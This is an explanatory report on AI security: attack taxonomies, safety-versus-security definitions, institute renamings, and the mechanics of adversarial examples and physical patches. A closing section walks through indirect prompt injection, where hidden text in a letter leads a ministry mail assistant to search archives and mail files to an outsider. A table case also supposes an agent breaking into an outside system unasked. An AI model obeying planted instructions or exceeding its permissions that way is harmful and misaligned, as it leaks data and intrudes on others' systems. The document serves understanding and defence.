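# AI security and the adoption of AI in critical applications

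## Learned systems and how they can be attacked

A learned system is software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Attackers can defeat such systems in ways that ordinary security measures do not stop. Some writers on AI policy claim that this weakness keeps learned systems out of critical applications, which are uses where a failure can kill people, disrupt essential services or harm national security.

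AI security is the field that deals with these attacks and the defences against them, though definitions of its scope vary. The Belfer Center's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a Harvard policy paper, calls the methods behind current AI "systematically vulnerable" to a new type of attack. A brief from the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, argues that security problems have kept American companies and government agencies from getting the full value of AI agents, systems that take actions with tools over many steps. This is a claim about how insecurity affects adoption, which is easily confused with a claim about how it should affect adoption. If an army fields an insecure system without hesitation, that is evidence against the claim that insecurity holds adoption back, but not against the claim that it should.

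An attacker can succeed against a machine-learning system without any access to the network it runs on, according to CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University. The attacker might paint a lorry in an odd pattern and park it under a drone, or send an ordinary e-mail to an office where software reads the mail. Firewalls, passwords and software updates keep intruders out of a computer, but they do little against attacks like these.

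### Training and use

A model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers inside it, its weights. Write it as $f_w(x)$, where $x$ is the input and $w$ stands for the weights. To train it, a developer collects $n$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with its correct answer $y_i$, and chooses a loss function $L$ that measures how far the model's answer is from the correct one. A computer then adjusts the weights, a little at a time, to make the average loss small:

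$$\min_w \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_w(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ to lower the loss on the examples, without anyone specifying what a tank looks like. Whatever the model has learned about tanks is in $w$. After some testing, the developer deploys the model, which computes $f_w(x)$ for each new, unlabeled input $x$. The weights usually stay fixed after deployment, although some systems keep retraining on fresh data.

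The formula also shows roughly where a learned system can be attacked. An attacker can tamper with $x_i$ and $y_i$ before training, with $w$ afterwards, or with $x$ when the system is used.

A working product contains more than the function. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023) uses "model" only for the learned parameters and "AI system" for the whole assembly, including sensors, preprocessing software, hand-written rules and hardware. Two invented but realistic systems will serve as examples.

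One is an object detector on a reconnaissance drone. Its developer trains it on aerial photographs in which people have drawn boxes around vehicles and labelled each vehicle's type. In flight, the detector takes each camera frame and outputs a list of boxes, each with a class ("lorry", "tank") and a confidence score. An analyst or another program then examines the boxes. This is predictive AI, in which a model sorts an input into categories or estimates a number.

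The other is an assistant that reads official mail for a government ministry. It is built on a large language model, a kind of generative AI. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the internet. People don't need to label the text, because it already contains each correct answer. The developer then fine-tunes the model on a smaller set of good responses that people wrote. Next, people compare pairs of responses, and a separate reward model learns to predict their preferences. Reinforcement learning then shifts the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly.

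Once the assistant is running, its behaviour depends on the text it receives as well as on its weights. The ministry's software combines a system prompt (standing instructions from whoever built the application), the official's request, and any relevant letters or files, and feeds them to the model. If the assistant can also search archives or send mail, it is an agent. The model's output names a tool, and the software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's next input. This repeats until the job is done.

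### Where an attacker can get in

An attacker's first opportunity to interfere with a learned system is through its training data. The drone's photographs may come from public collections, and contractors may have drawn the boxes, so a stranger can influence both the pictures and the labels. The mail assistant is more exposed, and its data is harder to oversee, because its supplier gathered text from all over the web. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to tamper with such data. Dataset publishers often distribute a list of links instead of the content itself, so anyone who buys a domain on the list can decide what the next developer downloads from it.

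Attackers can also target a model's weights, either copying them to obtain the model or changing them to control how it behaves. The aircraft carrying the detector's weights may come down in hostile territory. The assistant's weights are stored on a supplier's servers, or on anyone's if the supplier has released them openly. Most buyers did not train the model they use, so they inherit any flaws or backdoors it contains. Eigner, Eresheim and colleagues (2021) argue in *Towards Resilient Artificial Intelligence* that testing a black-box model for hidden backdoors is virtually impossible, so a military ends up trusting the vendor. Researchers have built detection methods, but these tend to assume a particular kind of backdoor, so the concern remains.

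Learned systems can also be attacked through their inputs. People on the ground choose what appears in front of a drone's camera, and the operator cannot require them to log in first. Anyone with the ministry's address can send text to the assistant.

Connected tools matter much more for the assistant than for the detector. A false detection may appear on a map or point a second sensor the wrong way. An assistant that can open web pages takes in more material from strangers, and one that can send mail gives an attacker a way to get documents out.

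### What the attacker is after

Security engineers traditionally classify harm by which of three properties it damages. Confidentiality means that only people entitled to information can access it. Integrity means that data remain unaltered and a system does what its owners intend. Availability means that the system works when its users need it.

Integrity, availability and confidentiality also apply to learned systems. An adversary can compromise the detector's integrity by getting it to report a tank column as an empty road, and its availability by provoking so many false alarms that the analysts switch it off. Working out which vehicle types the detector recognises compromises its confidentiality. For the mail assistant, the corresponding failures might be a summary that leaves out an urgent warning, a planted instruction that sends the model into an endless task, and a private letter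 forwarded to an outsider.

Researchers who study attacks on machine learning tend to say "privacy" where other security specialists say "confidentiality", and Vassilev and colleagues do the same. The term can mislead, because stealing a model's weights then counts as a privacy compromise even if no personal information is involved.

Attacks on generative AI can have a fourth goal, misuse enablement, in which the attacker wants the system to do something its owner has tried to prevent, such as producing output that could help someone hurt others. The other three goals don't describe this well, because the system may stay available, leak nothing and give the user exactly what they asked for.

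### The NIST taxonomy

The report by Vassilev and colleagues is publication AI 100-2 of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards body, and the current edition dates from March 2025. Its authors come from NIST, the American and British government institutes for AI safety and security, Northeastern University and Cisco. NIST offers it as voluntary guidance and a common vocabulary for a literature that had become hard to survey. A July 2024 search of one preprint server found more than 11,354 items since 2021. The report covers attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning. It excludes errors that nobody provoked, as well as break-ins at the computers that host a model, which it leaves to conventional cybersecurity.

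The three main types of attack on predictive models are evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input to a trained model in use so that the model misjudges it. The altered input is called an adversarial example.

Poisoning attacks take place during training. Availability poisoning corrupts the training data to make the model perform poorly overall. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answers on a small number of inputs that the attacker cares about. Backdoor poisoning plants a hidden response to a trigger. For example, a drone's detector might work normally until a vehicle appears with a certain marking on its roof. Model poisoning tampers with the weights directly, or with the updates that feed into them.

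Privacy attacks extract information from a trained model. Data reconstruction recovers the content of training records. Membership inference determines whether a particular record was in the training set, which can be sensitive by itself if the set is, for example, a study of patients with a rare disease. Property inference uncovers a fact about the training set as a whole, such as the share of records with some attribute. Model extraction uses queries to learn about the model's architecture or weights. Energy-latency attacks, which fall outside the three families, feed the model inputs that make it use far more time and power than it should.

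The part of the taxonomy that covers generative AI is newer. In slides on the 2025 edition, Vassilev lists agents, supply-chain attacks and the main classes of prompt injection among the updates.

Supply-chain attacks reach an organisation through data or models it obtained from others. In data poisoning, the attacker plants material in the scraped web pages or human feedback that a developer trains on. In model poisoning, the attacker offers a ready-made model with hidden behaviour for others to build on.

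In direct prompting, the attacker is a user who types prompts into the model. A jailbreak is direct prompting that gets around the restrictions on a model's output. Prompt extraction gets the model to reveal its system prompt, and data extraction gets it to repeat training text or documents that the user was not supposed to see in full. If users can also change the model's weights, either through a fine-tuning service or because the supplier released them, they can remove its refusals entirely with further training. The report calls this fine-tuning circumvention.

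In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material that the model will read later, and the victim is often the user. For example, an attacker sends an email containing an instruction to forward certain messages to an outside address, and the user's mail assistant follows it.

Attacks on agents are of the same kinds as attacks on other generative systems, but an attacker who hijacks an agent can make it run code or send data out of the system it works in.

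### Threat models

No system is secure against every attacker, so a claim that one is secure is meaningful only relative to a threat model, a description of who the attacker is and what that attacker wants, knows and can access. Vague threat models have harmed the field. Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of defences that their inventors tested against weak attackers and that stronger attackers then broke.

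Attackers can be grouped into three categories by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its architecture and training data. This is a strong assumption about a real attacker, made mainly to test how the system performs in the worst case. The white-box category also includes adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system and works through the same interface as any other user. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights.

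The taxonomy separately lists the capabilities an attacker may have, six for attacks on predictive models and four for attacks on generative ones. One of the six is really a restriction, since the attacker can add training examples but cannot choose their labels. The table matches the main attacks with the access they usually need and the goals they can serve.

| Attack | What the attacker must control | Goal |
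|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Inputs at the time of use | Integrity |
| Availability poisoning | Part of the training data | Availability |
| Targeted poisoning | Part of the training data | Integrity |
| Backdoor poisoning | Part of the training data, and later inputs | Integrity |
| Model poisoning | The weights | Integrity or availability |
| Energy-latency attack | Queries to the model | Availability |
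| Reconstruction, membership and property inference | Queries to the model | Confidentiality of training data |
| Model extraction | Queries to the model | Confidentiality of the model |
| Direct prompting | Queries to the model | Misuse, confidentiality or integrity |
| Fine-tuning circumvention | The weights, or a service that adjusts them | Misuse |
| Indirect prompt injection | A document, page or message the model will read | Integrity, availability or confidentiality |

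Real attacks don't always fit neatly into the table's categories. Poisoning a generative model can also enable misuse, for example when a planted phrase later works as a jailbreak on any request. Attackers also combine methods. Model extraction is often a step toward another attack, because an attacker who has learned the weights has moved from black-box to white-box access.

Small changes in a threat model can matter a great deal. Suppose a vehicle crew wants to avoid detection by a drone. They have no copy of the detector and cannot query it, and they may never find out whether a disguise worked. They control only their own appearance. But if one drone comes down intact, the crew's engineers have the detector's weights and can test disguises in a workshop until one succeeds.

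The obvious attacker of the mail assistant is an outsider with an e-mail account. The outsider may know nothing about the ministry's software, but if the ministry bought a commercial model, he may be able to rent the same one and practise on it. A filter on incoming mail would not stop an official inside the ministry, who does not need to plant anything because he can ask the assistant directly for files that it can search but he cannot.

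Vassilev and colleagues hold that appropriate mitigations must exist before anyone deploys AI in critical domains. They deliberately don't address how an organisation should decide whether to use a system, given the attacks and the limits of the defences. They also set no acceptable level of risk because, they say, it depends too heavily on the application.

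## What AI security means, and how it differs from cybersecurity and AI safety

NIST's taxonomy leaves out errors that no attacker caused, which most people would call safety problems, and break-ins at the computers that host a model, which are ordinary cybersecurity. Other writers on AI security often include one or both. Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) concede in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* that researchers, policymakers and practitioners still define "AI security" and "AI safety" inconsistently. This inconsistency matters for the claim about adoption because only some of the problems people call AI security give buyers a reason to hold back.

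### Three uses of the term

In its technical sense, AI security means protecting AI systems against deliberate attack. The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *AI Security and Innovation Act* (June 2026) would have a federal centre evaluate and improve defences against model tampering, data leakage, prompt injection, model extraction, jailbreaks, supply-chain attacks and "model serialization attacks". Serialization means saving a model as a file. Some file formats can carry program code along with the weights, so opening a malicious file may run an attacker's program.

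People also use the term for AI's effect on hacking and on defence against it. A criminal can have a model search a bank's software for flaws, and the bank can have a model search for the same flaws first. The AI is a tool here, and it may be working exactly as its developer intended. When Britain renamed its AI institute in 2025, TechRadar interpreted the new name in roughly this sense in its headline, *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*, although cyber-attacks were only one of the concerns the institute listed.

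Finally, AI security can mean protecting AI developers from theft. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model without the developer's restrictions. This overlaps with the technical sense, since the weights are part of an AI system, but the victim here is the developer. If a spy copies the weights behind the ministry's mail assistant, the assistant keeps answering as before, and the ministry may never notice.

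A ministry that worries about attackers planting instructions in its email has a reason to delay buying an AI assistant. AI-assisted hacking threatens the ministry whether or not it buys one, and might push it to buy defensive tools. Theft of model weights is mostly a problem for the supplier and for the state that wants to keep the technology from its rivals. So the claim that insecurity holds back adoption is mainly about attacks on the AI systems themselves.

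### Dividing safety from security

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes the two fields by intent. It defines AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm to people, environments or institutions, even when its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use are uncertain. It defines AI security as a system's ability to withstand intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations, preserving their confidentiality, integrity and availability. A security problem therefore involves an asset, an adversary who wants to exploit it and a vulnerability that makes this possible. Model theft and data poisoning are both security problems under this definition.

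They explain the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may corrupt the message $m$, so Alice attaches a checksum, $S = \mathrm{CRC}(m)$, a short number that anyone can compute from the message by a public rule. Bob receives some message $m'$ and checks whether $\mathrm{CRC}(m') = S$. This catches accidental changes but doesn't stop Eve, who, unlike noise, can write a different message, compute its checksum by the same rule and send both. To detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a message authentication code, $S = \mathrm{MAC}(m, k)$, which depends on a secret key $k$ that only she and Bob hold.

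*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang et al., 2024) instead distinguishes safety from security by what each protects. Safety protects the surroundings from the system, and security protects the system from malicious outsiders. The paper treats intent as a separate dimension on which the two fields have tended to differ. The two approaches usually agree, but they differ when an attack causes an injury. If someone hijacks a self-driving car and it hits a pedestrian, Qi and colleagues would call the hijacking a security failure and the injury a safety failure.

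The fields also set themselves different mathematical problems. Safety work can often minimise an average loss, as ordinary training does, over a fairly stable distribution $D$ of situations. In security an opponent picks the worst case. If $\delta$ is a change the attacker makes to the input, $\Delta$ is the set of changes within his power and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over $D$, the defender's problem becomes

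$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\; \max_{\delta \in \Delta}\; L\big(f_w(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

Past accident rates predict the average loss well but the worst case poorly. Qi and colleagues write that an attacker who can create the conditions for a one-in-a-million failure may be able to exploit it every time.

Qi and colleagues also argue on practical grounds that organisations which manage only safety or only security tend to forget the other. American makers of medical devices already worked under risk-management rules for safety, but the Food and Drug Administration still had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure they considered cybersecurity. Congress legislated on the same point in 2022. In AI, a US National Science Foundation research programme on safe learning systems explicitly excluded work on securing them against adversaries, while DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded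 such work under another programme. Qi and colleagues also searched one developer's technical report on a language model and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, never in the sense of AI security. They worry that when academics ask for "AI safety" rules and mean to include protection against attackers, policymakers who use the term more narrowly will leave that protection out.

Translation adds to the confusion between safety and security, because Chinese and Russian each use a single word (*anquan*, *bezopasnost*) for both. The distinction mattered in nuclear diplomacy. The United States could share safety techniques more freely than security techniques, because sharing the latter might have exposed weaknesses in its own systems. A country that signs an agreement on "AI safety" may later find that its partner meant security as well.

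Safety and security are separate goals even when they are managed together, and they sometimes conflict. Adversarial training, in which a developer trains a model on inputs altered to fool it, can make the model more resistant to attack but less accurate on ordinary inputs. For example, a vehicle detector trained to resist deceptive paint patterns might miss more vehicles under normal conditions.

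### The trouble with intent

Critics can object that intent is a poor way to separate AI safety from AI security, because the same weakness can cause accidents and enable attacks. A detector that misses vehicles in unusual light will miss them on a hazy morning and when an attacker creates that light on purpose. Lin and colleagues concede much of this, accepting that an adversary can exploit a model's predictable biases and that a model with an "overly trusting nature" is easier to manipulate through prompt injection. Fixing such a weakness is both safety work and security work. If an organisation gives the two jobs to separate departments, each may assume the other is responsible for the weakness.

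Intent can also be hard to establish, because the operator of a chatbot sees what people typed but not why. Qi and colleagues acknowledge a grey area in which casual users feed a system hostile inputs out of curiosity or for amusement, and they cite the 2016 failure of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot.

Chang and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving intent out of their definitions. They define AI security as ensuring accountability and protecting AI systems from unauthorised use, attacks on availability and compromise of integrity. They define AI safety as helping to ensure that systems behave ethically, reliably, fairly, transparently and in line with human values. They include accountability in security because agents increasingly act with permissions that belong to people, who need to audit and control what the agents do. The two categories still overlap, because transparency about an agent's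 actions counts as security while transparent behaviour by a system counts as safety. Cisco also sells security products, so it has an interest in a wide definition.

The objection seems right about flaws, many of which are neither safety flaws nor security flaws until somebody encounters them. It is a weaker objection to using intent to guide testing. An engineer can estimate how often fog defeats a detector by flying it on a hundred foggy mornings. But the engineer can't estimate from ordinary flights how often a disguise will defeat it, because that depends on who is trying and how hard. A safeguard that fails against attackers can still be useful. Qi and colleagues argue that training chatbots to refuse harmful requests reduces accidental harm, even though determined users get around it.

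### What cybersecurity leaves out

Cybersecurity means protecting computers, networks and data against unauthorised access, alteration and disruption. The crew of the painted lorry does not need unauthorised access or a bug in the detector's code.

In July 2022, CSET and Stanford University's cyber policy centre brought together security specialists, machine-learning researchers, lawyers and officials to ask how far existing security practice could deal with weaknesses in AI systems. Musser and colleagues wrote up the results. In ordinary software, a vulnerability is often a particular mistake that the vendor can correct with a patch. A weakness in a learned system usually comes from how the training data and training algorithm interact, so a developer may not be able to predict it before training has finished. Testing won't reliably find it either, because nobody can try every possible input.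 Removing it may require retraining the model, which can be expensive, can make the model worse at its ordinary work and is sometimes infeasible.

A model's weaknesses can also change as its owner keeps retraining it on fresh data, which can remove one vulnerability and introduce another. If a company tunes a separate copy of a model for each of many devices, each copy may have different weaknesses, and a fix for one may fail on another.

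It is also not always clear what counts as a vulnerability. Musser and colleagues mention a person who wears sunglasses and so makes it harder for a facial-recognition system to identify him, which may or may not be an attack. They borrow their definition of a vulnerability from an established guide for security researchers, which describes it as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. This definition doesn't require a bug, so flaws in learned systems can qualify. But it does require a policy, and often nobody has written one. A bank can easily say who may read an account, but it is much harder to say which sentences in an incoming letter may influence the summary that the ministry's assistant writes. A sentence that explains why the matter is urgent should influence the summary and one that tells the assistant to ignore all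 other letters should not, but many sentences fall between these two cases.

The law has a similar gap. The main American anti-hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, often depends on whether the attacker gained unauthorised access to a computer, which many attacks on AI don't involve. The act also forbids damaging a computer without authorisation, and it defines damage broadly enough that it might cover some of these attacks. The workshop's members advised against a new law because they feared that a ban on "AI hacking" would be too broad and thought that other laws probably covered malicious attacks already.

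Participants were fairly optimistic about the tools security professionals already use to handle vulnerabilities. The public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme gives each disclosed flaw an identifier, a scoring system rates how serious it is, and a procedure called coordinated disclosure governs how its discoverer and the vendor deal with each other. Participants thought these tools were probably broad enough for many AI vulnerabilities and saw no reason to create a separate set. But they warned organisations not to hand the work to existing security teams without extra training and resources.

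The last step differs because an operator who cannot fully repair a flaw will more often leave the system running and try to limit the damage. This difference is serious for a critical application, because whoever approves the system has to accept a known weakness instead of waiting for a patch. In 2023, organisations also had no standard way to track who used which models and datasets, so even when a flaw was well described, people had to guess how many systems it affected.

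### How much is ordinary cybersecurity after all

Much of AI security is arguably still ordinary cybersecurity. Model weights are files, training data sits in managed storage, and an agent sends mail through an account whose permissions an administrator can restrict. Several threats in the House bill, including data leakage and malicious model files, would be familiar to a security engineer who had never trained a model. Lin and colleagues list encryption, access control and secure supply chains among the defences of AI systems. Qi and colleagues observe that weak or shared passwords can undo good encryption and that unpatched software stays open to known attacks. They say AI security researchers have studied such operational issues less, and they expect these issues to matter more as AI enters more security-critical uses.

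Even the manipulation of algorithms is not new. Musser and colleagues point out that people have been trying to get past spam filters for decades.

They also give an example of an ordinary software choice becoming a learned weakness. Most machine-learning libraries processed images by default with functions that attackers could exploit. A developer could easily choose safer functions at the start. But a model trained on images processed in one way does not transfer easily to images processed in another, so a developer who noticed the problem too late had to do substantial retraining.

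Although the sceptic may well be right about most of the work, a competent security department can't cover the whole field. It can keep thieves away from the ministry's servers and stop a hijacked assistant from sending mail to outsiders, but it can't make the assistant reliably distinguish which sentences in a letter are orders.

### Six test cases

The table applies these definitions to six cases. The second column separates safety from security by intent, following Lin and colleagues, and the third by what needs protecting, following Qi and colleagues. The last column shows whether conventional cybersecurity covers each case.

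| Case | By intent | By what needs protecting | Ordinary cybersecurity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief uses a stolen password to enter a server that holds model weights | Security | Security | Yes |
| A sticker hides a vehicle from a detector | Security | Security, and safety if harm follows | No |
| A detector fails in fog | Safety | Safety | No |
| A user talks a model into giving weapons advice | Security | Both | Mostly not |
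| A criminal sends phishing mail that an AI wrote | Unclear | Safety, and security if he had to defeat a safeguard | Yes, for the recipient |
| An agent breaks into an outside system unasked | Safety | Safety | Yes, for the system's owner |

The password, sticker and fog cases are easy to classify. Lin and colleagues class a self-driving car's difficulty with a sudden downpour as a safety problem, and fog is similar. The sticker is the clearest example of what AI security adds to cybersecurity, because someone attacks the system on purpose and conventional controls don't prevent it.

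Critics of jailbreak research say that a jailbroken model's bomb-making instructions are naive and impractical, so they do little harm. Qi and colleagues answer that the safeguard is a critical property of the system, and that breaking it is a security failure whatever the quality of the instructions. They think such failures should be studied now, because the harm is likely to grow as models improve. Their argument depends on that forecast, since a broken safeguard would be a defect with little consequence if models never gave useful advice.

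The division by intent does not clearly cover phishing emails written with AI. The criminal intends harm, but he uses the AI system, perhaps exactly as anyone else would, rather than attacking it. Lin and colleagues define AI security as resilience against attacks on the system, which would exclude this case, yet their list of security concerns for chatbots includes preventing intentional misuse to produce disinformation or malicious code. The recipient defends against such an email in the same way as against phishing written by a human.

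The agent that breaks into an outside system is the hardest case to classify. Nobody attacked the agent or told it to break in, so for its developer this is unintended harm, which both academic definitions place under safety. The owner of the outside system has still suffered an intrusion and would turn to the same people for help as with any other. Chang and colleagues, who require accountability, could reasonably classify the case as AI security. That use of the term is broader than protection against deliberate attack, and reports of agents acting outside their instructions have made it more common.

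### The renaming of the British and American institutes

Governments have broadened the meaning of "security" further. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the UK AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as people using AI to make chemical or biological weapons, hack computers, commit fraud or sexually abuse children. The institute gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and it would assess the risks of advanced models with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.

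Most of this list concerns what people might do with AI, so it doesn't fit any of the three uses of "AI security" well. It clearly covers the phishing and the weapons advice, but not the sticker.

The institute would no longer look at "bias or freedom of speech". Kyle nevertheless said that its work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that his department would deal with bias through other programmes, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge. He added that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from malicious people, and that Britain must not ignore them. On that account, the institute's remit includes failures without an attacker, despite its name. The AI Security Institute is now part of the Cabinet Office, and its current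 mission statement is broader still. Its stated aim is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, with no mention of attackers.

Critics objected for different reasons. One, quoted in the trade publication UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, was "deeply concerned" that the institute had cut bias from its scope, and feared that a range of harms would go unaddressed. *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), from the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, took no position on the merits of work on bias and focused on malfunctions. It argued that if the institute studied only harms with a clear perpetrator, it would resemble an inspector who ignores the safety of an aeroplane and worries only about who is flying it. Systems that failed in electricity grids or on the battlefield could do great damage even if nobody intended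 harm. Kyle's letter partly addresses this complaint, but with a sentence rather than a research programme.

The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) raised a point closer to AI security in the technical sense. The institute saw the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that Britain was moving towards using advanced models in defence, and warned that such models have cyber vulnerabilities that could themselves threaten national security.

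The American change came on 3 June 2025, when the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its tasks included developing guidelines for the security of AI systems, making voluntary testing agreements with developers, and running evaluations focused on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". CAISI would also look for backdoors and other covert behaviour in the AI systems of adversary countries. These tasks cover more of AI security in the technical sense than the British list did. Another task, guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, has little to do with security in any sense.

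Lutnick named no research topic that the centre would abandon. He said that national security had long been a pretext for "censorship and regulations" and that such standards would no longer limit innovators. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, took this as a real shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness. Others saw continuity. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in a statement that the group published in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (MacKenzie).

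The centre's later record supports Carson on testing. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations and signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Developers often gave it models with safeguards reduced or removed so that it could measure the models' capabilities. Its record on influence is worse. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the administration had sidelined the centre despite its strong technical staff, and in June 2026 stopped it from publishing its assessments of models.

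By November 2026 the centre had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* traces the term to an executive order that September, which told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" while keeping the same legal definition for the time being. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026) reported that the centre had no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared the administration might alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry, while others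 thought being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money.

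## Attacks through inputs: altered images and planted instructions

An attacker can control much of what a learned system does just by choosing what it sees or reads. This kind of attack is called evasion when it targets the drone's detector, and Eigner and colleagues describe evasion as the most common attack on deep-learning models. It is called indirect prompt injection when it targets the ministry's mail assistant.

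### How small changes add up

Evasion in its simplest form needs only multiplication and addition, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy showed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). A linear classifier gives each pixel $x_i$ a weight $w_i$ and adds up the products:

$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i$$

Suppose the detector reports a vehicle whenever the score $s$ is above zero. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$ lowers the score most by darkening every pixel with a positive weight and brightening every pixel with a negative one. If the $n$ weights have an average size of $m$, the score falls by $\varepsilon m n$.

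Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, the detector's weights have an average size of 0.01, and an attacker changes each pixel by 0.01. Each change lowers the score by only about 0.0001, but together they lower it by 0.01 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 1.0. A vehicle that scored 0.8 now scores −0.2, and the detector reports an empty road. A person would see no difference between the two pictures, because each pixel has moved by two or three of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image.

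Random noise of the same size does almost no harm. It pushes some pixels the wrong way and others the right way, so the effects mostly cancel. In this example, the score typically moves by about 0.01. A model can therefore work well on grainy camera images and still fail on images altered by an attacker.

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough near any given picture for the same trick to work. In place of the weights, the attacker uses the gradient of the loss, which measures how the model's error responds to each pixel:

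$$\eta = \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_w(x), y)\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the change added to the picture. Training software already computes gradients, so the attack takes little computation. On a standard set of handwritten digits, a linear model's error rate in distinguishing 3s and 7s rose from 1.6% to 99% after the attack. A deep network got 89.4% of altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%, so its confidence scores did not reveal the errors. These changes were large (0.25 per pixel) and visible, although people could still read the digits. For a photograph, a change about the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image altered a well-known network's answer.

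The linear explanation is probably incomplete. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the explanation's main assumption and found that many regions, in which the network follows different linear rules, tend to lie between an original picture and its altered version. The arithmetic still proves that a linear model with enough inputs has this weakness, but it doesn't fully explain why the attack also works on deep networks.

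Different models often misjudge the same altered picture, even when they have different designs or training data. The vehicle crew from the earlier example might therefore find alterations that work by practising on their own detector.

### Patches on real objects

The crew can alter only the part of the drone's camera image that shows the surface of their vehicle, but they can change the brightness there as much as they like. Suppose a printed patch covers 100 of the 10,000 pixels in the linear example, or 1% of the picture, and shifts each by 0.5 in the harmful direction. The score falls by 100 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5, half as much as in the invisible attack.

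This effect depends on the viewing conditions. At twice the distance, the patch covers a quarter as many pixels, and the score falls by only 0.125. Haze that halves the contrast also halves the effect. The effect of a change in angle is harder to calculate, because the change squashes the pattern and moves its light and dark areas onto pixels with different weights, where some may help the detector.

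Attackers can allow for this by designing the patch for many views at once. If $t$ is a randomly chosen combination of distance, angle and lighting, they look for the patch $\delta$ that does the most damage on average:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{t}\; L\big(f_w(t(x,\delta)),\, y\big)$$

Designing a patch this way usually weakens its effect in the best view but helps it work in the others. The patch may still fail in conditions that the attackers didn't simulate.

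A second sensor makes the crew's problem even harder. A thermal camera measures heat, and a pattern of light and dark paint isn't designed to affect it, so the crew needs a disguise that works on both sensors at once. The extra sensor helps only if the system acts when the two sensors disagree. If software discards the thermal reading whenever the ordinary camera shows an empty road, the patch still works.

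Eigner and colleagues make a similar point about the realism of attacks on reinforcement-learning agents. In many experiments, the attacker could alter everything the agent saw at every step, which they consider possible in theory but difficult in practice. In the experiment they consider most realistic, the attacker was another player in the same environment and could affect what the victim saw only through its own behaviour. This made the victim perform worse, but nobody had yet used the method to make a victim take a specific action chosen by the attacker. Hiding a vehicle is closer to making a victim perform worse than to controlling what it does.

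### How a planted message hijacks an assistant

Prompt injection has a different cause. In a well-built database application, the programmer marks which part of a query is a command and which is data, and the machine enforces the distinction. A language model receives the system prompt, the official's request and the incoming letters as one stream of tokens. Developers add markers to show where each part begins and train the model to give some parts more authority than others, but this is only a learned tendency. The model has no reliable way to tell an instruction it should follow from text that merely contains one.

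Suppose an outsider writes an ordinary letter to the ministry and includes a passage meant for the assistant, perhaps in white type on a white background. The passage presents a search for certain files as a routine step in handling the letter. When an official asks for a summary of the new mail, the software adds the letters to the model's input. If the attack works, the model outputs a request to search the archive, and the software carries it out, as it does all such requests. The software adds the files to the input and, at the model's request, mails them to the outsider. The model then writes a normal summary.

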